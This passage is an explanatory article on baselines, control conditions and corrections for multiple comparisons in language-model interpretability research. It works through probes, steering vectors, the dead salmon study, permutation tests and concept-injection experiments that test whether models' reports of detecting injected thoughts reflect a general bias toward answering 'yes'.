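# Baseline comparisons in studies of language-model internals

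## What is measured inside a language model, and what a baseline is

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. In doing so, it computes millions of intermediate numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability studies these numbers to explain how the network arrives at its output. Researchers train small programs to read information from the numbers, change some of the numbers and observe how the output changes, or have a second model describe them in words. They usually report an effect, which is a score or a change that is larger than some point of comparison, called the baseline. What the effect means depends heavily on which baseline the researchers chose.

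### Layers, activations and logits

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Each block adds its results to the existing list at each position, so the list is a running total of what the layers so far have contributed.

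An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer and text position. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Counting only the running total after each layer, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, so a researcher has many places to look for an effect.

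A single number in an activation rarely means anything on its own, because a network can represent more concepts in an activation than there are numbers in it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that much of the evidence suggests concepts correspond to directions instead. A direction is a set of fixed proportions in which all 4,096 numbers change together, some up and some down.

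After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final text position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a standard function then turns the logits into probabilities, which the model uses to choose the next token. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model refines a representation layer by layer, and researchers can apply the final conversion early to see which tokens score highest at an intermediate layer, though the result may be noisy in the early layers. Because the representation changes between layers, a claim that holds at layer 20 may not hold at layer 5.

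### Five things researchers do with activations

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. They collect activations for sentences with known labels, such as true or false, then fit the probe on some of the sentences without changing the model and score it on the rest. A high score shows that the information is recoverable but not that the model uses it, so Zhang and colleagues want controls and follow-up tests before anyone makes a claim about function.

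A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has numbers, and training rewards the network for rebuilding the activation accurately and for using few features. Researchers name the features only after training, often by looking at the texts that activate each one most. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs and concludes that differences in the studies' aims and settings make it hard to say how well the method works.

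A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change what the model does. They often compute one by averaging the activations for texts about a concept and subtracting the average for texts about other things. They multiply the vector by a chosen strength before adding it. In concept injection, they add a concept's steering vector and then ask the model whether it notices anything.

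Other experiments remove or swap components. Ablation sets a component's output to zero or to an average value. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different prompt. For example, if a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher can replace an activation with one from a sentence about the Colosseum and see whether the logit for "Rome" rises. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. They usually test this by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking that the behaviour remains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, says that such interventions establish causal relevance only for the range of inputs researchers tested.

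A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes verbalizers called activation oracles, which answer free-form questions about an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer together with another network that has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores well when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, whether or not the description is true. Anthropic, the company behind the work, warns in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the descriptions sometimes include details that were not in the original text.

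### Above chance and above baseline

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has learned to represent the truth of a sentence. They train a probe on activations from layer 20 and test it on 100 new sentences, half of them true. The probe gets 70 right. They then copy the model and replace the copy's weights (the values that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs) with random numbers. They train the same kind of probe on the copy's activations, and it gets 68 of the same 100 sentences right. This example illustrates every basic term for comparing results.

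| Term | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | One setting of an experiment, such as one layer, one injection strength or one concept | Layer 20 of the trained network |
| Chance level | The score that guessing would give | 50% |
| Null model | A system that researchers build to lack the mechanism in question | The copy with random weights |
| Control condition | A run that shares everything with the test condition except the factor the claim is about | Same probe type, layer and sentences, on the random copy |
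| Baseline | The result with which researchers compare a claimed effect | 50% or 68%, depending on the claim |
| Net effect | The effect in the test condition minus the effect in the control condition | 2 percentage points |

The probe scores 20 points above chance and 2 points above the random network. The 20-point margin is evidence that someone can use these activations to sort true sentences from false ones better than by guessing, which may be enough if the researchers only want a working classifier. But the question was whether the model has learned to represent truth. Only the 2-point margin can be evidence of that, because a network with random weights has learned nothing and still scores 18 points above chance.

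The random copy can score 68% because it still turns different sentences into different activations, which preserve information about the words. If the true sentences in the set happen to use different words from the false ones, a probe can use that difference to classify them, and the probe on the trained network may be doing the same. The trained model may still represent truth despite the small net effect, because the probe could score well using wording alone. A better test would use sentences whose wording doesn't indicate whether they are true.

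Chance level is the weakest baseline because beating it rules out only guessing. The chance level also depends on the proportion of test sentences that are true. If 70 of the 100 test sentences had been true, a program that always answered "true" would have scored 70%.

The measured size of an effect depends on the comparison. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate this with coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of caffeine. Comparing it with water adds the effect of everything else in the coffee, and comparing it with drinking nothing adds the effect of the fluid as well. All three comparisons are legitimate, but only the first isolates caffeine. Similarly, comparing a trained model with the random network measures what training contributed, and a claim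 about something else would need a different control.

A control can also reveal a problem nobody was looking for. Hunter and colleagues imagine a version of the coffee experiment in which some participants wait in a room where a television shows live election results. If blood pressure also rises in people who received no drink, something other than the drinks is raising it. A null model that scores well above chance is the same kind of warning.

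### What a p-value is

Results vary from one run to the next, so researchers use statistical tests to judge whether luck could explain a score. A test starts from an assumption, usually that there is no effect, and a p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if that assumption and the rest of the statistical model were correct. This is essentially the American Statistical Association's definition, which Etz explains for non-statisticians in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?* In the invented example, someone who guessed on all 100 sentences would get 70 or more right about 4 times in 100,000, which is the p-value for the trained network against chance. Researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05, which they should fix before seeing the data.

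The random network passes the same test. A guesser would get 68 or more right about twice in 10,000 tries, so both results are statistically significant, and the tests against chance don't distinguish between them.

A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that there is a 1% probability that the effect is absent, or that luck produced the result. The calculation assumes that there is no effect, so it cannot give the probability that this assumption is true. A small p-value also does not mean that an effect is large or important. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that in a large study even a trivial effect, or a small flaw in the assumptions, can produce a significant result. Studies of language models can often be this large, because a researcher can easily run a model on thousands of prompts. A result that misses the cut-off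 does not show that there is no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

These misreadings are common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found them even among people with advanced statistical training. Some statisticians have proposed dropping the phrase "statistically significant", but the American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defended significance tests when properly applied and interpreted.

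### Three ways a significant result can mislead

A significant result in one condition can mislead because it was the best of many tries, because nobody compared it directly with the other conditions, or because it also appears in a control condition. Collecting more data helps with some of these problems more than others.

Suppose the researchers had trained a probe at each of the 32 layers and reported only layer 20, which had the smallest p-value. With a cut-off of 0.05, one or two of the 32 tests would on average come out significant even if no layer held any relevant information. The probability of at least one such false positive in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate, and it grows with the number of tests. The p-value for layer 20 does not account for this, because its calculation assumes that the result was not picked for being small. The researchers can fix the problem by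 testing only the chosen layer on new data. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend using one part of the data for choosing and another for testing. Repeating the whole search on a larger set of sentences and again reporting the best layer would not fix the problem, because a cut-off of 0.05 produces the same share of false positives at any sample size.

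The missing comparison is easier to overlook. Suppose a probe gets 60 of 100 sentences right at layer 20 and 58 of 100 at layer 12. Compared with guessing, the p-values are about 0.03 and 0.07, so layer 20 is significant and layer 12 is not. The layers differ by only two sentences, which is too little to conclude that the model represents truth at layer 20 but not at layer 12. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe inferring a difference because one result is significant and the other is not as very common and incorrect. Researchers should instead use an interaction test, which tests whether an effect differs between two conditions, and they can often run it on the data they already have. More data would make this test better at detecting a real difference but would not replace it, because separate tests on a larger sample might find both layers significant.

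When a control condition shows the same effect, collecting more data makes the wrong explanation look more convincing. Suppose that adding a steering vector for honesty makes a model admit errors more often, but a random vector of the same length does so just as much, perhaps because any large disturbance makes the model agree with whatever the user suggests. Testing ten times as many prompts would shrink the p-value and estimate the increase more precisely, but only the run with the random vector can show that the increase has nothing to do with honesty.

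Once researchers have a control, more data becomes useful again because it narrows the uncertainty about the net effect. A 2-point gap on 100 sentences could easily be luck, whereas the same gap on 100,000 independent sentences would clearly differ from zero, though it might still be too small to matter. If the control shows most of the original effect, the study has a flaw that the researchers cannot fix in the analysis. Hunter and colleagues therefore advise running controls in a small pilot first, while there is still time to change the design.

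## What statistics says about a significant result in one of several conditions

A researcher who adds a steering vector to a model has to choose a layer and a strength, and usually doesn't know in advance which will work. One solution is to try a grid, such as 8 layers by 5 strengths, and report the setting with the clearest effect. The reported p-value then looks like the result of a single test, although it was selected from 40 tests.

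### How 40 tests produce a false positive

Suppose the vector does nothing at any setting, and the researcher tests each one with a cut-off of 0.05. Each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, two of them both avoid it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, and m of them with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself m times. For any cut-off α, the family-wise error rate is therefore

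1 − (1 − α)^m

If a researcher runs 40 independent tests at α = 0.05 and there is no real effect in any of them, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. On average, the researcher will get two.

The number of tests is not always obvious. Makin and Orban de Xivry describe an experiment with three factors, which have two, three and three levels. The standard analysis tests each factor, each pair of factors and all three together. That makes seven tests, with a 30% chance of at least one false positive.

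Picking the best setting also exaggerates the effect. An estimate's standard error is how far chance typically moves it from the true value. If the true effect is zero at all 40 settings, the largest of the 40 estimates will on average be about 2.2 standard errors above zero. If only one setting had been tested, an estimate that large would have a p-value of about 0.03. For a useless probe tested on 100 sentences, half of them true, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the best of 40 such probes would score about 61%. With 10,000 sentences, the best would score about 51%. Real effects are exaggerated too, because the best setting is usually one where chance raised the estimate.

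### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for the grid. The probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent, so it is at most 40 × 0.00125 = 0.05. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the correction for 120 tests with a family-wise limit of 1%, so each p-value has to be below about 0.00008 to count as significant.

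Holm's procedure has the same limit on the family-wise error rate as the Bonferroni correction and never yields fewer significant results. With 40 tests, the researcher sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40. If it passes, the researcher compares the second with 0.05/39, the third with 0.05/38, and so on until one fails. The cut-off can rise because, if the first finding was correct, only 39 tests can still produce a false positive. If the first finding was false, further false positives don't raise the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one.

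The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × i/40, and declares that result significant along with every result that has a smaller p-value. The table shows all three procedures applied to the six smallest p-values from an invented set of 40. The other 34 are above 0.05.

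| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 2 | 0.0010 | 0.00125 | 0.00128 | 0.00250 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.00125 | 0.00132 | 0.00375 |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.00125 | 0.00135 | 0.00500 |
| 5 | 0.0060 | 0.00125 | 0.00139 | 0.00625 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.00125 | 0.00143 | 0.00750 |

Without correction, all six would count as significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and five under Benjamini-Hochberg. The fourth counts under Benjamini-Hochberg even though it misses its own cut-off, because the fifth meets its cut-off. Papers often report the Benjamini-Hochberg result as an adjusted p-value, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the formula. Each p-value is multiplied by the number of tests and divided by its rank, and its adjusted value is the smallest result at that rank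 or any later one. The result is 0.052 for the fourth p-value and 0.048 for the fifth, so both have an adjusted value of 0.048.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a survey of many settings, where a few false positives do little harm. It is less suitable for a paper whose main claim depends on one result, because it limits only the average share of false positives among the significant results. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small language models compressed to save memory, applies Benjamini-Hochberg to 436 comparisons and Holm to the nine tests behind its main claim.

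### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of why these corrections matter comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into thousands of small cubes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. With a cut-off of 0.001 per voxel and no correction, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

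The researchers then applied one correction for the family-wise error rate and another for the false discovery rate. Neither left any significant voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 0.05 to 0.25. The standard corrections gave the right answer, and the researchers used the study to argue for them. In the journal article of the same title, Bennett, Baird and colleagues report that 74% of the relevant fMRI studies in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used a correction, but only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session had.

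People often cite the salmon study as evidence that fMRI itself is unreliable. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) partly blame the article's only figure, which shows the uncorrected result. The article mentions only in the text that nothing survived correction. The abstract of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also leaves out the correction, and attributes the finding to "standard analyses of the time". That paper is mainly about how interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which correcting for the number of tests would not prevent.

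### Correlated layers and the permutation test

With a cut-off of 0.001, chance alone should produce about 8 significant voxels out of 8,064. The salmon had 16, and several were next to each other. Neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because standard processing blurs the image, so false positives tend to cluster.

The same is true of layers. Each layer adds to a running total, so the activations at layers 20 and 21 share most of their content, and a lucky result at one will often recur at the other. Significant results at two neighbouring layers are therefore weaker evidence than two independent results. This overlap also lowers the family-wise error rate below 87%. If all 40 settings always gave identical results, the rate would be 5%. The Bonferroni correction still protects against false positives but is stricter than it needs to be, as Bennett and colleagues also note for fMRI.

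A permutation test on the maximum accounts for the overlap. For a steering experiment, the researcher records the largest effect in the grid, then randomly swaps the labels "steered" and "unsteered" within each prompt. The same swaps apply at all 40 settings, so neighbouring layers remain as similar as they were. The researcher records the largest effect in the relabelled data and repeats the relabelling thousands of times. The p-value is essentially the share of relabellings whose largest effect is at least as big as the real one.

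Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this idea to test whether the activations of the language model Mistral-7B place demographic groups close together when those groups give similar answers in Pew Research Center surveys. The study measured the match as a correlation, separately for six types of group, such as age combined with political party. The parts of the model searched included 1,024 attention heads, the parallel components of its attention blocks. After random relabelling, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type of group. In the real data, the best heads scored between 0.45 and 0.74 and passed the test for all six types. A correlation of 0.4 would have looked impressive for a head chosen in advance, but a search over this many heads can find one by chance.

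The number of relabellings or random draws limits how small the p-value can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares the effect of deleting a chosen direction from a model's activations with the effect of deleting 500 random ones, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. At the 0.05 level, that is small enough for a Holm correction across its eight main tests, but not for a Bonferroni correction across 40 settings, which would take at least 799 random directions.

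Relabelling must also account for which observations are independent. In another experiment, Robbani replaced activations for one group with those for another at each of the 32 layers in turn. Each type of group had 240 test items, made from 12 pairs of groups with 20 questions each. Items from the same pair share that pair's quirks, so the test treated the 240 items as 12 observations. Counting dependent items as independent makes evidence look stronger than it is. Makin and Orban de Xivry calculate that a correlation across 10 participants must reach 0.63 to be significant, but only 0.44 if researchers wrongly count each participant twice.

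### Choosing on one half, testing on the other

A permutation test shows whether the best setting does better than chance, but the estimate of its effect remains too high. Choosing the setting on one half of the data and testing it on the other addresses both the significance test and the estimate. The second half involves only one test, so the ordinary cut-off of 0.05 applies. The luck that favored the setting in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the search doesn't inflate the new estimate.

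Robbani reports scores from before and after this step. For groups defined by age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to between 0.59 and 0.63. For groups defined by race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, so much of the original figure came from the search. The best head for race and religion changed so much between random splits that Robbani calls the choice a lottery. The results give some evidence of a match for these groups, but not of where in the model it is.

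Splitting leaves less data for each step, and it works only if the halves are separate. If nearly identical prompts appear in both, a head that scores well by chance on one half can score well on the other for the same reason. Robbani therefore ran a second check, choosing heads with three wordings of the prompt and scoring them on a fourth.

### Significant at one layer but not at another

Even a result that remains significant after correction does not show that one layer differs from another. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and he and Hal Stern published the argument as an article in 2006. One experiment finds an effect of 25 and another finds an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is 2.5 standard errors from zero and has a p-value of about 0.012. The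 second is only one standard error from zero, which is not significant.

These results don't show that the two effects differ. The difference between them is 15, and its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, because both estimates are uncertain. The difference is therefore only 1.1 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.29. It would have to be about 28 to be statistically significant.

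The problem also arises with p-values further from 0.05. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, another post on Gelman's blog, considers two runs of an identical experiment, one with a p-value of 0.2 and the other with 0.005. The results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, so luck could easily explain the gap, even though most readers would call the first a failure and the second strong evidence.

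This calculation becomes an interaction test if the two experiments are two layers. At each layer, the researcher subtracts the result without steering from the result with steering. The test then asks whether the effect at layer 20 minus the effect at layer 12 differs from zero:

(steered − unsteered at layer 20) − (steered − unsteered at layer 12)

Studies of language models have an advantage because researchers can run the same prompts at both layers. Some prompts are easy to steer at any layer and others are hard, and comparing the layers prompt by prompt removes this variation. In Gelman's example, if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall from 14.1 to 6.3. The same difference of 15 would then be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. A direct comparison can therefore find real differences that separate tests at each layer would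 not show, as well as rule out false ones.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared how well different layers of two language models predict people's brain activity. For every pair of layers, it calculated the difference in accuracy for each participant, then randomly reversed the signs of these differences 10,000 times to see how large an average difference chance would produce. It did this for 416 brain regions and corrected across them with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It applied the correction separately to each pair of layers, so the correction doesn't account for searching for the most striking pair.

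A claim that an effect occurs only at layer 20 needs even more evidence. Direct comparisons have to show that the effect is larger at layer 20 than at each of the other layers, and the effect at those layers has to be close to zero, with little uncertainty. A non-significant result at a layer doesn't establish that the effect there is close to zero. *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study*, by Poldrack, Fletcher and colleagues (2008), makes the same point about brain regions and recommends that researchers who claim a region is inactive report effect sizes and confidence intervals.

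### How common the missing comparison is

Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles from five leading journals. In 157 of them, the researchers wanted to compare two effects. They used the correct test in 78 and made the error at least once in the other 79. The reviewers also checked 120 articles in cellular and molecular neuroscience and found at least 25 with the error and none that used the correct test.

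Nieuwenhuis and colleagues judged that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the 79 cases, so not all of these papers reached a wrong conclusion. In the rest, the non-significant effect pointed the same way as the significant one, and the articles gave too little information to tell whether the test would have been significant. One error they describe is comparing several brain areas and claiming that an effect is specific to the only area where it was significant, which is very similar to claiming that an effect is specific to one layer of a language model.

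These counts don't measure how often the error occurs in research on language models, but the way researchers display results may encourage it in both fields. *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps* warns that readers often assume coloured voxels differ reliably from uncoloured ones, although each voxel was tested separately. A chart that colours only the significant cells in a grid of layers and strengths can lead readers to make the same mistake.

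### Objections to correcting

An effect that appears at only one layer can be real, because layers do different work. A correction for multiple comparisons does not require effects to be widespread, only more evidence when researchers searched for the location. If an earlier experiment had already pointed to layer 20, researchers could test that layer alone at 0.05 in a new study. Very localised effects can also remain significant after correcting for a search. Robbani found one head in layer 11 whose match with the survey data was significant for all six types of group, even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,024 heads.

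Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a real effect is 2.8 standard errors in size. A single test at 0.05 will detect it about 80% of the time, but with the Bonferroni cut-off for 40 tests this falls to about 33%. Returning to 80% takes roughly twice as much data. That may be impossible for a brain-imaging study with few patients, but a language-model study can often run twice as many prompts, though the added prompts need to be more than rewordings of the existing ones.

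Correcting for multiple tests sometimes changes none of the results. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports nine interaction tests, chosen in advance, of whether heavy compression harms a model's ability to define rare words more than its ability to write them. Eight were significant after Holm's correction. Once eight of nine tests have passed, Holm's method applies the full cut-off to the last p-value, so at the usual 5% level the remaining test would not have been significant even without correction.

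Taylor and colleagues object mainly to hiding results that miss the significance cut-off. Doing so treats weak evidence as evidence of no effect, and small changes in the sample can alter which results are reported. In their fMRI example, removing one participant from a group of 47 reduced the number of significant clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another. They recommend displaying every result and highlighting the significant ones. For a grid of 40 settings, that would mean publishing all 40 effects with their uncertainties, which would also show readers how large the search was.

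Testing the control condition on its own after finding a significant interaction can produce too many false positives. Ko (2025), in *Understanding false positives in control conditions*, simulated 100 million datasets, each with a treated group and a control group measured twice. The control group had no true change. Whenever the treated group changed significantly more than the control group, Ko tested the control group separately. The rate of false positives in these tests depended on the power of the interaction test, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. The rate was 22.0% at 5% power and 11.4% at 20% power, and it fell to about 5%, the rate expected from the significance cut-off, when power was near 80%.

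This happens because a gap between two groups can look large when the treated group rises or when the control group falls by chance. Selecting the largest gaps therefore also selects control groups that fell by chance. Ko demonstrated this with brain scans from 24 healthy volunteers who had received no treatment. Ko added an artificial effect to 11 regions in half of the volunteers but detected only one region, where the control group showed a significant decrease. Testing the control group across the whole brain found no change.

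In a steering study, a random vector might seem to reduce the behaviour at the few layers where the real vector looks best. Researchers shouldn't build a theory on this apparent reduction without new data. However, choosing layers this way biases the control's result in the opposite direction from the claimed effect, so it cannot explain a control that shows the same effect as the test condition.

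### Effects that are large and repeatable but not specific

A result can remain significant after every correction above and still appear in a control condition. Suppose the honesty vector from the earlier example raises the rate of admitted errors by 25 percentage points and a random vector raises it by 24, each with a standard error of 1. The difference is 1 point with a standard error of 1.4, which is little evidence that the effect is related to honesty.

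Comparing an intervention directly with a control can show whether an effect is specific to that intervention. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) studies how models list the members of a category, and uses steering to change how often they switch from one cluster of related items to another. At each layer, it compares the switch rate under steering with the rate under random noise of the same magnitude. The test pools the counts from all runs and categories, which may make the evidence look stronger than it is if results within a run are related. Still, it addresses whether the steering direction matters, which a comparison with unsteered runs could not do.

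Robbani's head in layer 11 shows that a control can weaken a result that has passed a strict correction. The prompts for different groups differed only in the words that named them, such as "Democrat" or "Hindu", and groups with similar names might also have similar opinions. A baseline that used only the similarity of these words correlated with the survey data at 0.21 to 0.64. After Robbani removed its contribution, the head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five types of group. For race and religion, the correlation fell from about 0.3 to 0.23 (p = 0.056), although before the control it had passed a correction for 1,024 tests. Randomly relabelling the groups breaks their link to both the wording and the opinions, so the permutation test could not show which of the two the head had matched.

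## Asking a model whether it notices an injected concept

Concept-injection experiments, like Robbani's search for attention heads, need both a control and a correction for multiple tests. A model may answer that it detects an injected thought because it registered the change to its activations, or because the vector makes "yes" a more likely answer to any question.

### How researchers inject a concept

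Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, developed the method at Anthropic and tested it on the company's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activation just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activation for the same request about 100 other words, which removes what all such requests have in common:

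vector = activation for "bread" − average activation for the other words

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" about specific words and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. Lindsey began adding the vector, multiplied by the chosen strength, just before this question and kept adding it while the model wrote its answer.

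A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. It counted an answer as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. Answers that named the concept first did not count, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey considers the initial report of an injected thought the result that needs explaining. Naming the concept is less surprising, since steering any model toward bread makes it more likely to mention bread.

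### Lindsey's results on Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Lindsey tested strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spaced evenly through each model, with 50 trials per combination. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well there.

A rate of 20% is about 10 successes in 50 trials. Because it comes from the best setting, luck may have raised it, but luck is unlikely to explain all of it. If the true success rate were 3%, 10 or more successes in 50 trials would occur about twice in a million tries, so the result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 settings. Lindsey also tried a prompt that told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could mention the concept without claiming a detection. The detection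 rate was 18% over 50 trials.

In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported a thought. A model with a true false-positive rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time, so the rate could be slightly above zero. The false-positive rate also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. The model appeared to recognise the concept in only 2 of 50 injected trials.

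Lindsey also tested for a general bias toward "yes" by injecting the same vectors before 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Half were factual, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

### The "yes" bias in Llama-3.1-8B

This second control matters because the ordinary control trials contain no injection. If the injection itself pushes the model toward "yes", those trials will show no false positives however strong the push is. To detect a push, researchers have to keep the injection and change the question. The full comparison has the form of an interaction test:

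(injected − not injected, detection question) − (injected − not injected, unrelated question)

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made this comparison with logits in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. They showed the model a short sentence, added a concept vector at the sentence's tokens, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. They then subtracted the logit for "NO" from the logit for "YES". They tested each of 10 concepts with each of 10 sentences at 40 settings (8 layers and 5 strengths), for 4,000 forward passes, or single runs of the text through the model.

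Without an injection, the difference was −3.96, a clear preference for "NO". Hahami and colleagues subtracted this baseline and calculated accuracy from the adjusted values, with 50% as chance. Accuracy reached 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5, but it exceeded 60% at only five of the 40 settings, four of them at layer 0.

The 97.3% is not the share of trials in which the model answered "YES". At that setting, the injection raised the logit difference by 3.19 on average, from −3.96 to −0.77, so the average still favoured "NO". Considering only the two answers, these averages correspond to a rise in the probability of "YES" from about 2% to about 32%.

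The researchers then injected the same vectors before factual questions whose answer is "no". At layer 0 and strength 5, the logit difference rose by 3.22, compared with 3.19 for the detection question, so the net effect was 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03 logits. The table gives averages over the five strengths for some layers.

| Injected layer | Shift on the detection question | Shift on the factual questions | Net effect |
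|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.02 |

Across all 40 settings, the mean net effect (the shift on the detection question minus the shift on the factual questions) was −0.01 ± 0.03 logits, and the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999. The correlation would be just as high if every detection shift were twice the matching factual shift, so only the subtraction shows that the shifts are the same size and the detection effect is absent. From layer 8 on, the average shift is toward "NO", equally for both kinds of question.

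The model's yes-or-no answer therefore gives no evidence of detection beyond a shift that also affects its answers to questions about breathing underwater. Correcting for the 40 settings or running more trials would not have revealed this.

The problem also appears in Mistral-22B, an open model almost three times as large. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes Victor Godet's finding, published on the forum LessWrong, that injection in this model produced similar shifts for the detection question and for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?"

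### Why the comparison needs logits

Lindsey's control counted how often the model answered "yes", and this count can miss a large shift toward "yes". Suppose an injection adds 4 to the logit difference between "yes" and "no" for every question. If a detection question starts at −4, it moves to 0, and the probability of "yes" rises from 1.8% to 50%. If a question such as "Is the Earth flat?" starts at −8, it moves to −4, and the probability rises from 0.03% to only 1.8%. In 50 trials of the second question, a researcher would have about a 40% chance of seeing no "yes" at all, and could wrongly conclude that the injection affected only the detection question.

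This example would also be compatible with Lindsey's control trials, because a question that starts at −4 has about a 16% chance of producing no false positives in 100 trials. But some of his 20 control questions, such as whether the model has a special interest in fruits, have less obvious answers than a question about the shape of the Earth. A general push should have changed some of those answers, so his control is still evidence against such a push.

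Lindsey mentions that an injection might simply make the model less confident, which could distort comparisons even in logits. If it halved every logit difference, a question at −8 would move up by 4 and one at −4 by only 2. Subtracting one shift from the other would then give a net effect of 2 logits, even though the injection affected both questions in the same way. Control questions should therefore start from about the same logit difference as the detection question.

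Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, compared the two kinds of question in much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. They used the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which depends only on the logit difference. In trials where the model had denied an injection, the ratio at intermediate layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, a difference of about 2 to 7 logits. For ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio substantially. A general push toward "yes" would have raised the ratio for both kinds of question.

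### Tasks that a push towards "yes" cannot solve

Hahami and colleagues also designed two tasks without a yes-or-no answer. In the first, they give the model ten numbered sentences, add a vector to one of them, and ask which sentence contains the injected thought. They compare the logits for the numbers 1 to 10 and repeat the test with the vector in each position. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy reached 88% at layer 2 and strength 5, compared with 10% by chance.

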